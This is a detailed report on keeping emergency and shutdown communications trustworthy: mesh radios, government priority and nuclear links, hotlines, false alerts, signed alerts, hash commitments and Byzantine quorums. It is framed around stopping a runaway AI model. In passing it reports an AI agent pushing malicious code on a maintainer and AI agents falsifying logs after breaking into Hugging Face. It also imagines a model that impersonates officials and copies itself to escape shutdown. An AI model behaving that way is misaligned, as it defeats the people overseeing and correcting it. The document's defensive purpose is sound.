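Most figures on phone-to-phone apps count downloads. *Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility* cites a 2014 Guardian report that 40,000 people in Iraq had downloaded FireChat, an early mesh app, while the government was censoring the internet. Boing Boing's *Download Bitchat to communicate in an emergency* puts the figure for Bitchat during the 2025 protests in Nepal at 50,000 people. That is about one in 600 people in Nepal. At that density, a Bluetooth mesh could form in a packed square but not across a city.

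Nobody seems to know how many messages these apps delivered, and there is little evidence on how well they work in crowds. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that Bridgefy failed to cope with heavy traffic at protests, when its users most needed it. People also have to install an app before a shutdown, because the app store may be unreachable afterwards. Briar can send a copy of itself from one Android phone to another, but the recipient then has to trust the person handing over the file.

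Taiwan, which is preparing for disasters and a possible Chinese blockade or invasion, has run a more organised trial of LoRa. During the country's first drill with deliberately slowed mobile networks, the police, health and education departments of Yunlin County operated 118 Meshtastic devices. Domino Theory reports that the county set up the system in a few weeks with help from volunteers, and obtained devices made outside China's supply chain. The report doesn't give the share of messages that arrived. Over 1,000 devices were active across Taiwan, and Ching estimated that they covered 80% of the island, but he did not expect people ever to depend on the system fully.

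### Why compromised phones defeat the system

In Case 3, a LoRa mesh without internet links is an out-of-band channel. In Case 4, it loses most of that protection because a phone connected to a Meshtastic radio can read decrypted messages, send messages as its owner and copy the private key. An attacker who controls the director's phone can therefore send a shutdown order with a valid signature from the director's radio. Bridgefy, Bitchat and Briar run entirely on the phone, so they use the same device as the network people are trying to avoid.

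Updates spread the same risk to many people at once. Anyone who takes over a developer's account can send a malicious version to every user, and most phones install it automatically. LoRa radios need updates too, usually through a computer. Small open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, and the AI agent in AISI's incident report tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. Refusing all updates would be no safer, because radios with the 2025 key flaw would keep it. A group could instead wait a few weeks before installing non-urgent updates and keep a few spare radios on the older version.

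Some LoRa devices have their own screen and keyboard and work without a phone, though their software could still contain a flaw. Because a thief can extract the keys from an unattended radio, Meshtastic advises against storing private channel keys on rooftop relays, which can pass on messages without those keys.

Even an attacker who controls a phone can't forge an order whose one-time tag the director worked out on paper. The attacker can still stop the phone from sending the order, or from showing it to the operator when it arrives. To have a chance of noticing, the director and operator need a deadline for the operator's reply and another channel to try if she misses it.

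## Government continuity communications and public warnings

Few governments would trust a volunteer mesh network to carry orders to their armed forces. They have spent far more on continuity of government, the arrangements that allow a state's leaders to keep making decisions and communicating during a catastrophe. These systems serve officials who already hold codes and know whom to call. Warning the public is harder because codes shared with millions of people would not stay secret.

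### How American officials reach each other

The best-known American system, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), still uses the ordinary phone network but gives its calls priority, which helps when many people are calling at once. Users dial an access number, a personal PIN and then the number they want. On mobile phones, users of the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) dial *272 before the number to get priority. Officials counted about 10,000 GETS calls in the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and said that about 95% got through.

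Both services depend on commercial carriers' equipment, so they fail if that equipment fails, and their calls are no safer than others if an intruder controls it. The PIN identifies the caller to the phone company but not to the person who answers, so an impostor with a stolen PIN would reach the data-centre operator sooner than an honest caller without one.

SHARES, the shortwave programme whose operators took over communications at Puerto Rico's hospitals in 2017, works without the carriers. It links more than 3,000 stations belonging to government bodies, infrastructure companies and relief charities. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, uses its own shortwave network, the FEMA National Radio System, to communicate with state emergency centres. Stations in either network can communicate directly, but email gateways can reintroduce a hidden dependence on the internet.

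The communication links to American nuclear forces are designed to survive a nuclear attack. Six AEHF satellites resist jamming by constantly changing frequency, and they can pass messages to each other without a ground station. Four E-4B aircraft serve as flying command posts for the president and senior commanders. The navy's E-6B aircraft trail a wire several kilometres long to transmit at very low frequencies (3 to 30 kilohertz), which reach submarines some metres under water. Large stations on land also transmit to submarines at these frequencies.

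Such a link carries roughly 200 bits a second, so the 600-character order that takes five minutes to read aloud would take 24 seconds to send. A submarine doesn't normally reply, because transmitting could reveal its position. Its crew therefore can't challenge the sender, and the message has to include proof of its origin.

| System | Users | Needs commercial carriers? |
|---|---|---|
| GETS and WPS | Officials and key staff in industry | Yes |
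| SHARES | Government bodies, companies and charities | No, if stations connect directly |
| FEMA National Radio System | FEMA and the states | No |
| AEHF satellites | National leaders and the armed forces | No |
| E-4B and E-6B aircraft | National leaders and nuclear forces | No, for their own radio and satellite links |
| Very low frequency stations on land | Submarines | No, for the transmission itself |

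Funding for the nuclear links looks secure. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. The air force signed a $13 billion contract in 2024 for a successor to the E-4B, with work planned until 2036. Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract in 2025 for new protected satellites.

The civilian systems are more exposed because they depend on much smaller annual budgets. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs GETS, WPS and SHARES, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it is unclear how much this has affected the three services. SHARES may be fairly robust because its members own their stations, but somebody still has to assign frequencies and run its nets.

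### Britain and Switzerland

Britain also gives selected officials priority on commercial mobile networks. Its police, fire and ambulance services use Airwave, a separate radio network built for them. The government plans to replace Airwave with the Emergency Services Network, which will run largely on EE's commercial 4G network. This should give crews better data services, but an attacker who controlled EE's network could then disrupt both the public's phones and the emergency services' radios.

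Switzerland's police and rescue services, by contrast, have their own radio network, Polycom, and in 2019 parliament approved 150 million francs for a separate data network to link federal offices, cantons and operators of critical infrastructure. The plan calls for fibre-optic cables and two weeks of back-up power. This network would be out-of-band in Case 3, but its users could not safely use it to discuss an intruder who was already inside it.

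Britain also plans for a total loss of communication. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are delivered by hand and kept in a safe on board. The director could leave the operator similar sealed instructions, but an attacker could exploit them by cutting off the operator's communications, as with a rule about missed radio contacts.

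### How a nuclear order is authenticated

The details of American launch procedures are secret, but former officers such as Bruce Blair, who served in a missile crew, have described the outline:

1. The president consults advisers, if there is time, and chooses an option from a set of prepared plans.
2. A duty officer at a military command centre reads out a challenge, such as two letters of the spelling alphabet. The president answers with identification codes from a card that he carries or an aide keeps for him.
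3. The command centre sends the forces a coded message of about 150 characters, with the chosen plan and an authentication code.
4. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers take sealed authenticators from a safe with two locks. They break the seals and check that the code inside matches the message.
5. The two officers turn their keys together. A second crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same before any missile leaves.

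The president's card works like a challenge-and-reply table, while the sealed authenticator suits crews who cannot ask questions. The two-person checks stop an officer from launching alone and make it more likely that someone will notice a misread code.

These precautions depend on people looking after small objects. General Hugh Shelton, the most senior US military officer from 1997 to 2001, wrote that one of President Clinton's aides lost the codes and that nobody found out for months because inspectors who asked to see them accepted the aide's excuses.

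A correct code shows who gave the order, or at least who had the card, but not whether the order is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Under current policy the president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch. Senior officers have said they would refuse an illegal order, but that would not stop a legal order that was a terrible mistake.

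An authenticated order may also come from a president who has been deceived. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. Without that check, the president could have given an authenticated order in response to an attack that never happened. A data-centre director misled by falsified logs could make the same kind of mistake.

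### Lines between rival states

Two governments that distrust each other still need to be able to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year, the two countries opened the Moscow–Washington line. It was a teleprinter link, although films usually show a red telephone. Written text gave leaders time to have messages translated and to think about them.

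The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a back-up. Staff at each end sent test messages every hour so they would notice a break before a crisis. Accidents such as digging and ploughing cut the cable more than once. The two governments first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War in 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

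In November 2008, while India was responding to the terrorist attack on Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. According to Pakistani press reports, Zardari's staff put the call through without all the usual checks, and Pakistan placed its air force on high alert. Mukherjee had not made the call. The hoaxer used no voice-cloning software, and calling back over a line that both governments trusted might have exposed him within minutes.

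A line is also useless if the other side refuses to answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. According to 24.hu's *Katonai forródrótot hoznak létre az USA és Kína hadseregei között* (2025), Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced in November 2025 that the two countries would set up military channels to prevent conflict. He left the details to later meetings.

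#### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes ideas that negotiators discussed before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Each country might warn the other if it detected a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or if one of its own autonomous systems did something that could look like an attack. After the summit, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents.

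The United States and China still have to decide which AI incidents to report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

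The channel seems not to have opened by late November 2026. On 11 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still creating it, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

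Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either leader promised.

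None of these reports explains how the staff would authenticate an alert. This is a serious gap if the alert concerns an AI that can imitate officials, because the AI could pose as each government to the other and assure both that the incident was over. Delivering secret keys through embassies, as Moscow and Washington did, would still work.

Even an authentic alert could be wrong if it relied on falsified logs. VOA mentions AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. It would therefore help if officials stated in each alert which facts were still unconfirmed.

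### False alarms sent to the public

In the United States, an authorised official uses software that digitally signs an alert and sends it to IPAWS, a FEMA gateway. The gateway checks the signature and passes the alert to broadcasters and mobile carriers. Most people receive the alert without this protection, because carriers send it to phones without a signature and broadcasters may also pick it up from another station as coded tones that anyone can copy.

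In February 2013 intruders used the US Emergency Alert System to announce on a Montana television station that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves". Stations in a few other states broadcast similar warnings. The intruders had reached the stations' alert equipment over the internet, and some owners had never changed the manufacturer's default password. The same access would have let them issue a more believable false warning, such as one about a chemical leak.

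Replaying a recorded alert can also trigger a false one. In October 2014 a nationally syndicated American radio show played a recording of an old national test as part of a joke. Equipment at some other broadcasters recognised the codes in the recording and automatically passed on the alert. The regulator fined the company behind the show $1 million. Receivers could have detected the replay by checking the date in the codes, but some evidently didn't.

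Sirens can have the same weakness. One night in April 2017, someone used a radio signal to set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, and staff needed over an hour and a half to silence them for good. Worried residents couldn't tell from the sirens what was wrong, so they made more than 4,000 calls to 911, blocking the line they would have needed in a real emergency.

#### Hawaii's missile alert

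On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency, an authorised sender, sent a false alert to phones across the state warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating "This is not a drill." The agency had been running a drill at a change of shift. The recorded message that began the drill included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee, who later said he believed the attack was real, chose the live alert and confirmed it on his screen without needing a second person's approval.

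The correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, partly because the agency had no message ready for a false alarm. Governor David Ige learned within two minutes that the alert was false, but he had forgotten his Twitter password and did not announce it there until 17 minutes after the alert. The agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message.

A digital signature would not have helped, since it would have been valid. The two-person rule protects better against this kind of mistake, but both people may have heard the same misleading recording. The second person should ideally check the threat with a different source, as the air defence officers did in 1979.

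#### Spoofed alerts on phones

An attacker can send a fake alert to phones without access to the official system. In 2019 Gyuhong Lee and colleagues built a false mobile base station from commercially available radio equipment and modified open-source software, and used it to send fake presidential alerts to phones in a shielded test environment. From their tests and a simulation, they estimated that four 1-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium with a 90% success rate.

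The attack works because phones accept emergency broadcasts without checking that they come from a genuine network. Designers had a good reason for this, since visitors without a local subscription also need tsunami warnings. As with an attack on a mesh, an AI would need a transmitter nearby. An intruder inside a real carrier's network would not need one and could reach far more people.

### Letting everyone check a warning

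The public needs information that lets people check a warning but not create one. A code word printed in a leaflet to every household would not meet this need, because an attacker could read the leaflet too. Covering the word with a scratch-off panel wouldn't help, since anyone could scratch it off.

#### Signed alerts

A digital signature lets a phone check that an alert came from the government. The government keeps a private key, and phone makers install the matching public key in every phone. If the signature doesn't match, the phone rejects the alert or marks it as unverified. A modern signature can be as short as 64 bytes, so it fits easily in a phone alert, which has room for several hundred bytes. The phone also has to check the date and area in the signed text to guard against replays of old alerts or alerts meant for other places.

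Managing the keys is the harder problem. Hundreds of American agencies can issue alerts, and anyone who stole one agency's key could sign false alerts. FEMA's gateway could instead check each agency's signature and then sign every alert with its own key, but that would make the gateway a very attractive target. Phones also need a way to receive a new public key after a theft, and an attacker who controls that process can install a false one. In Case 4, a compromised phone can display any alert as verified.

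#### Printed commitments

A leaflet can provide a simpler check for a few foreseeable announcements. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text or number into a short fingerprint and is practically impossible to reverse. Officials choose a random secret code for each announcement and print only the code's hash on the leaflet, which commits them to that code. When they make the announcement, they reveal the code, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the printed one.

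The following example uses invented codes and a toy calculation, the remainder after dividing 5^code by 23. A real system would need far larger numbers.

| Announcement | Secret code | Number printed in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Boil your tap water | 7 | 17 |
| Leave by the north road | 13 | 21 |
| Ignore the last alert | 10 | 9 |

The leaflet contains the first and last columns of the table. To tell people to boil their water, officials broadcast the code 7. Residents can see that the announcement is genuine because 5^7 mod 23 is 17, which matches the number beside that instruction in the leaflet.

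Each code must belong to only one announcement. Suppose the leaflet had only one printed number, whose code meant "this message is official". An attacker who controlled the town's networks could block the order to boil water, take its code and send "leave by the north road" with the same code. Every resident who checked the code would find it correct. With separate codes, someone who learns the code for the boil-water order can only repeat that order. They could still do so months later, so each announcement also needs a separate code for each time officials might use it.

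The printed hash must be long enough to prevent guessing. Bitcoin mining computers together calculate about 10^21 hashes a second. A hash of 20 characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F, has 2^80 possible values, so an attacker with that much computing power could find a match in about 20 minutes. With 32 characters, it would take about ten billion years. Residents therefore have to compare 32 characters, and studies of key fingerprints suggest that many would skip some of them.

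Residents also need a device to calculate the hash, and a compromised device could mislead them. But any number of people can check the same code on different machines, including an old school laptop that has never been online. One correct result would be enough to raise the alarm. An attacker could also deliver false leaflets, so the town should post the genuine hashes at the town hall and in the library.

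#### Revealing the key later

A leaflet can't foresee every announcement. For an unexpected one, officials can use a method called TESLA, which Adrian Perrig and colleagues published in 2000:

1. Officials choose a secret key and print its hash in advance.
2. At noon they broadcast their message with an authentication tag calculated from the message and the key.
3. Residents or their devices save the message and the tag, which they can't yet check.
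4. At one o'clock, officials reveal the key. Residents check it against the printed hash and then use it to check the tag.

The tag binds the key to the exact text. After one o'clock anybody can calculate a correct tag for any message, so residents must reject everything that arrives later. Residents and the operator both need clocks that the attacker can't change.

Officials can use one printed hash to authenticate a hundred messages. They start with a random number, hash it a hundred times in succession and print the final result. The number just before the final result is the first key, the one before that is the second, and so on. Anyone can check a revealed key by hashing it until the printed result appears, but they can't use it to work out the next key.

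Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, began using a form of TESLA for its public signals in 2025, so that receivers can detect false ones. The delay before a signal can be checked is short because machines do all the checking. An hour's delay would be acceptable for advice about water but not for a missile warning. For a fast threat, people would have to act before checking, which is acceptable as long as the action would do little harm if the warning were false. Going indoors meets this condition much better than driving out of a city.

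#### Familiar broadcasts as evidence

A broadcast can also help one doubtful person check a stranger's claim. During the Second World War, British agents in occupied France sometimes had to borrow money from people who had no reason to trust them. An agent would let the lender choose a sentence, and the BBC would read it out among its coded messages a few days later. This showed that the agent was in touch with London. An impostor who tried to imitate the BBC would have needed a transmitter strong enough to drown out the real broadcast on the lender's radio.

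Radio signals and sirens reach a whole neighbourhood, so residents can check with each other that they all received the same warning. An internet stream would offer much weaker proof, because an attacker who controlled the network could change it for a single listener. Even a warning that everyone receives can be false, as when Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent out a missile alert in 2018.

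### The American plan for a severe cyber attack

The US government's framework for a large cyber attack is CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which dates from 2016. An annex lists tasks for responders, some of which suit an attack on communications. Responders should have "out-of-band communications mechanisms where traditional communications and/or systems are compromised". They should also help infrastructure companies set up temporary local voice and data networks if internet services fail, and have more than one way to warn the public. The annex doesn't specify equipment or frequencies. Its tasks on verifying identity concern access to buildings and computer systems, and don't cover how to check who is calling.

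CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, is vaguer still and has no equivalent of the out-of-band task. It tells agencies to have communications facilities ready for a major incident, but leaves CISA to decide later on communication tools "such as secure messaging apps and conference call systems". These tools usually depend on the public internet or phone network. Companies can report an incident to CISA by web form, email or phone, none of which would be trustworthy in Case 3.

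CISA says in the draft that no plan could give step-by-step instructions for every incident, and the draft was never meant to be a manual. Separate, possibly secret procedures may cover what it leaves out. But private companies own most American infrastructure, and they would have to know about any such procedures to follow them.

The plan attracted new attention in November 2026, after a week of disruption to Microsoft's services, flights and banks. US officials said they had no evidence that a coordinated or malicious act had caused the wider problems. On 28 November the Greek business site ot.gr summarised a Newsweek article about the highest of the plan's six severity levels, which run from white (level 0) to black (level 5). A black incident poses an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. Nearly two years after the 2024 update was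 published, the article still described it as a draft.

*National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* compares a level 5 cyber incident with the government's highest level of disaster, at which the country needs more help than any part of government can provide. Officials would need working communications before they could declare level 5. Under the 2024 draft, several federal agencies must agree on an incident's severity, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. An attacker who could impersonate those agencies to each other might delay the decision without damaging anything.

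Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, asked in the same coverage how people would make phone calls if services stopped working altogether. GETS and WPS would not help, because they need a working carrier. SHARES can pass some messages between organisations, but it can't connect millions of households. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, warned that criminals would exploit a long banking outage by phoning people and pretending to be their bank.

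In the draft, CISA encourages infrastructure companies to get to know its regional advisers and local FBI agents before an incident, which could still help with verifying identity. If the data-centre operator met them in person, she could exchange a challenge table with each one, though the draft doesn't suggest this.

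## Reaching a joint decision when some members may be compromised

An operator can use a challenge table to check who is calling, but stopping a runaway model may take several people acting together. Some of their messages will get lost, and some of the people may be deceived, coerced or working for the attacker, which no identity check reveals.

### Two sites and an unreliable link

Suppose the model is running in two data centres. Switching both off at once stops it, but if only one is switched off, the copy in the other will be alerted and may spread. The operator and her colleague at the other site share a radio link that sometimes loses messages, and neither will switch off her data centre unless she is certain that the other will too.

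The operator proposes acting at 03:00. She can't tell whether her message arrived, so she waits for an acknowledgement. Her colleague sends one, but can't tell whether it arrived, and knows that the operator won't act without it. So the colleague needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on without end.

Computer scientists call this the two-generals problem, after a story that Jim Gray introduced in 1978 about two generals who must attack together. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that when messages may be lost, no finite number of them can guarantee that both sides act together. Suppose some plan did guarantee this, and take the one that relies on the fewest messages. The sender of the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one side act alone, the receiver must act even if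 that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it relies on the fewest. A plan with no messages can't work either, because the colleague would never hear of the proposal.

*Common knowledge revisited* states that any correct solution guarantees that neither general ever attacks. Halpern and Moses also show that letting one side follow later doesn't help if the plan must still guarantee that it will follow.

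### A standing plan and repeated messages

The proof assumes that the two sides start without a plan and accept no risk. The operator and her colleague can change both conditions by agreeing beforehand that, after an authenticated "plan 4" message, both sites will switch off at 03:00 without further confirmation.

Everyone involved should hear the plan at the same meeting. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle in which children can work out that their own foreheads are muddy only after their father announces that at least one child has a muddy forehead. Each child may already see one, but from the announcement they also learn what the others know. Telling each child privately would not help.

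On the night, the operator sends the message five times. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of being lost (an invented figure), all five are lost about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). She can safely repeat the same text with the same tag, but if she changes the time, she needs a new line from her sheet.

Waiting for an acknowledgement doesn't reduce the risk that one site acts alone. Suppose the operator switches off only after receiving one, and her colleague also sends five copies of it. About 0.24% of the time, the order arrives but every acknowledgement gets lost, so the colleague, rather than the operator, acts alone.

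The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that losses are independent. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the probability of losing a message is often hard to characterise in such situations. An attacker who jams the link for ten minutes destroys every copy sent in that time. If there is a 1% chance that the whole link is down, the risk of losing every copy can't fall below 1%, however many the operator sends. She should spread them over several hours and frequencies, and send one by courier if there is time.

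### Why three members cannot tolerate one traitor

Even with a perfect link, a dishonest member can tell different people different things. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked when a group can still act together. Their traitors may say anything to anyone, whatever their motive. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All honest members follow the same order.
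- If the person giving the order is honest, they follow the order that person gave.

Suppose the director gives orders to the operator and a network engineer, and one of the three is a traitor. The director tells the operator to shut down, but the engineer then tells her, "The director told me to carry on."

If the engineer is lying, the director is honest and the operator must shut down. But the director may be the traitor, and may really have told the engineer to carry on. The operator hears the same words either way, so she has to shut down in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest engineer has to obey the order he received and carry on. A dishonest director can therefore get one of them to shut down and the other to carry on. Checking identities doesn't help, because every message came from the person it seemed to come from.

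Without signatures that members can show to each other, a group of n can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. For example, six people can't tolerate two traitors because three people can't tolerate one. If six could tolerate two, then three people could each play the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could tolerate one traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if members only have to act within ten minutes of each other.

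### Seven members and two traitors

Seven members are just enough for two traitors. The procedure of Lamport and colleagues takes three rounds:

| Round | Who speaks | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chair gives the order to the six others | 6 |
| 2 | Each of the six tells the other five what the chair said | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 3 | Each person who heard a report in round 2 repeats it to the remaining four | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |

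That makes 156 messages, or 52 minutes if each takes 20 seconds and only one person speaks at a time. For each colleague's report, a member takes the majority of the five versions she has heard. She then takes the majority of these five results and the order she received herself. If there is a tie, she follows the default action the group chose beforehand.

The third round is necessary. Suppose the chair is a traitor and tells A, B and C to shut down, but D and E to carry on. The second traitor, F, tells A that the chair ordered a shutdown and tells D that the chair said to carry on. After two rounds, A counts four to two for shutting down, while D counts three to three and takes the default action. In the third round, A to E compare what F told each of them and reach the same conclusion about F's report. They then all have the same count, so they either all shut down or all take the default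 action.

This covers only one person's order. To pool all seven members' opinions reliably, the group has to run the procedure seven times, which takes 1,092 messages and about six hours. A group of ten that tolerates three traitors would need 3,609 messages, or 20 hours, for a single order. If members combine the round 3 reports they send to the same person, a single order in the group of seven takes only 66 messages, though some are longer.

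The procedure also assumes that members know who is speaking, so the seven need 21 tables or sheets, one for each pair. They also need clocks and deadlines, or they can't tell a late message from one that nobody sent. A broken line counts against the limit as a traitor does, so an attacker who has recruited two members can exceed it by cutting one line.

### Signatures and pairwise tags

Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit because they let members prove what someone told them. In the group of three, the operator and the engineer show each other the director's signed orders. If the orders conflict, both know that the director is the traitor and take the default action. *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (2026) explains that a traitor can still sign anything in his own name, but anyone can forward the signed message and have others check it.

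A dishonest chair could still hold back a second signed order and release it to one member at the last moment. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by having each member add a signature when passing on an order, and by requiring more signatures on orders that arrive later. Suppose a message takes at most five minutes, clocks differ by at most one minute, and the chair starts at 03:00. Members accept an order with one signature until 03:06, with two until 03:12 and with three until 03:18. If there are at most two traitors, at least one of the three signers must be honest and will already have sent the order to everyone. With an honest chair and seven members, this takes 36 messages, or 12 minutes.

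A one-time tag can't prove to a third person who wrote a message, because either holder of the shared secret could have made it. If the operator shows the engineer the director's order and the secret numbers needed to check its tag, the engineer can't rule out that the operator calculated the tag herself. *On the Correctness of Speculative Consensus* (2022) makes the same point about computer networks, where such tags verify the direct sender but don't protect forwarded messages.

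Signatures need a computer, which is a serious drawback in Case 4. The printed hashes described for public warnings are a simpler substitute, although members still need a device to check them. The director gives every member two hashes, one of a secret code for "shut down" and one of a different secret code for "carry on". When he reveals a code, any member can forward it and the others can check it. If both codes appear, everyone knows he has given conflicting orders.

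### A radio channel that everyone hears

If all the members hear the same transmission, the director can't tell the operator one thing and the engineer another. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) shows that a group in which every member hears every transmission needs only 2f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them are compromised.

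Stations can reach a joint decision even if each hears only its neighbours. Khan and colleagues give the example of five stations in a ring, with one traitor. Station 1 sends a message to station 4 both ways around the ring, through stations 2 and 3 and through station 5. If station 3 alters the message, station 2 overhears the altered version and reports this to station 1. Station 1 can't tell whether station 2 or station 3 is lying, but one of them must be. Since there is only one traitor, station 5 is honest, and station 1 can rely on what station 4 sends back through it.

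| What the group uses | Members needed for 1 traitor | For 2 | For 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages with pairwise tags | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| A channel that everyone hears | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Signatures, to agree on one person's order | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Signatures, for a vote that traitors can't decide | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Real radio only approximates this, because a traitor can use a directional antenna or transmit when some members are in the silent zone. Pairwise tags also let a dishonest director read out a correct tag for the operator and a wrong one for the engineer, so that both hear the same order but only one accepts it. A digital signature avoids this because everyone who checks it gets the same result.

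### Quorums and limits on orders

Much of this work is necessary only when several people must take the same action. If one operator controls the switch, each member can send her a separate approval with a tag. She acts once she has a quorum, the minimum number of approvals for that action. If she is the traitor, no voting procedure will help at her site, which is a reason to require a second person there, as nuclear launch procedures do.

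With seven members and up to two traitors, a quorum of three ensures that at least one honest member approves any order that passes. A quorum above five would let the traitors block every order by refusing to approve it. A quorum of five also prevents two conflicting orders from both passing, provided each honest member approves only one of them. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, at least one of whom must be honest. With a quorum of four, the two groups might share only one member, and if that member were a traitor, he or she could approve both orders.

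But a high quorum is slow and may fail altogether. Suppose each honest member is reachable 80% of the time and the two traitors refuse. The operator would get three approvals 94% of the time, but five only 33% of the time. The rules could therefore make it easier to stop the machines than to start them again. These figures are only an illustration:

| Action | Approvals out of 7 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
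| Pause one job | 1 | None |
| Shut down the site | 3 | None |
| Restart the site | 5 | 24 hours |
| Change the members, keys or rules | 5, in person | 72 hours |

Each emergency message should trigger an action from a list the members agreed on in advance, and should never be able to change that list. It should apply to one site and expire within hours. An attacker who obtains one valid approval can then trigger a limited action, such as an unnecessary pause, but can't control everything that happens afterward.

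### Default actions when contact is lost

The operator needs a standing instruction for what to do if she hears nothing. Since jamming can trigger it, the members should choose the instruction that would do the least harm in a false alarm. Pausing a suspected runaway model while keeping its data costs money, but the operator can undo it, whereas leaving the model running may cause irreversible harm. Continuing may be safer for a hall that runs hospital records or the defenders' own machines.

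The operator can also apply the default in steps. After one missed contact, she could disconnect the suspect hall from the internet, and after a second she could pause its machines. Silence should never lead to a restart. An attacker might trigger the default repeatedly until the company tires of the interruptions and abandons the default, so the first steps need to cause little enough disruption that the company can tolerate repeating them.

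### An honest member who has been persuaded

A deceived member follows the procedure faithfully but votes for the wrong action, so she has the same effect on a quorum as another traitor. In the example, two traitors and one deceived member could shut down the site, but the traitors would have to deceive two more members to restart it.

In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, by deceiving members of its security council. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how people posing as a trading firm spent months getting to know Drift's staff by meeting them at conferences, helping to fix small problems and depositing over $1 million of their own money. The council had five members, and any two could approve an action. The attackers got two members to sign transactions in advance, and neither realised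 that these would hand over control of the exchange. The approvals never expired, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that the transactions ran weeks later. Once submitted, they took effect immediately, so the attackers emptied the accounts within minutes.

Meeting in person would not have exposed these attackers, because they had already done it. Crowell & Moring recommends requiring approval from a majority, such as three of five or four of seven members, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. If, for illustration, an attacker had an independent 20% chance of deceiving each member, they would obtain at least two approvals out of five 26% of the time, three out of five 6% of the time and four out of seven 3% of the time. A delay is acceptable for restarting a model, but a shutdown can't wait a day if the model is copying itself elsewhere.

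If a member gives the duress reply to signal coercion, the operator should silently count the approval as missing. Members who approve from different places are also harder to threaten at the same time.

### Many members misled by the same source

A larger quorum gives little protection if every member relies on the same information. Suppose seven members all check the same screen and always believe it. If there is a 20% chance that an attacker controls the screen, the chance of a false approval is 20% whether the quorum is two or seven.

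This happened to Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's main store of funds required three signatures. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the approval software, and changed the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page worked normally for everyone else. The signers were honest and their signatures were genuine, but the page showed them a routine transfer when they were actually giving the attackers control of the store, which held more than $1.4 billion.

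Some signing devices could have shown the real request on their own screens, but Rivas and colleagues note that its details were hard for a person to read. They suggest that a separate service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft. As at Drift, the approval that enabled the theft changed who was in control. A rule that ordinary approvals cannot make such changes could have stopped it.

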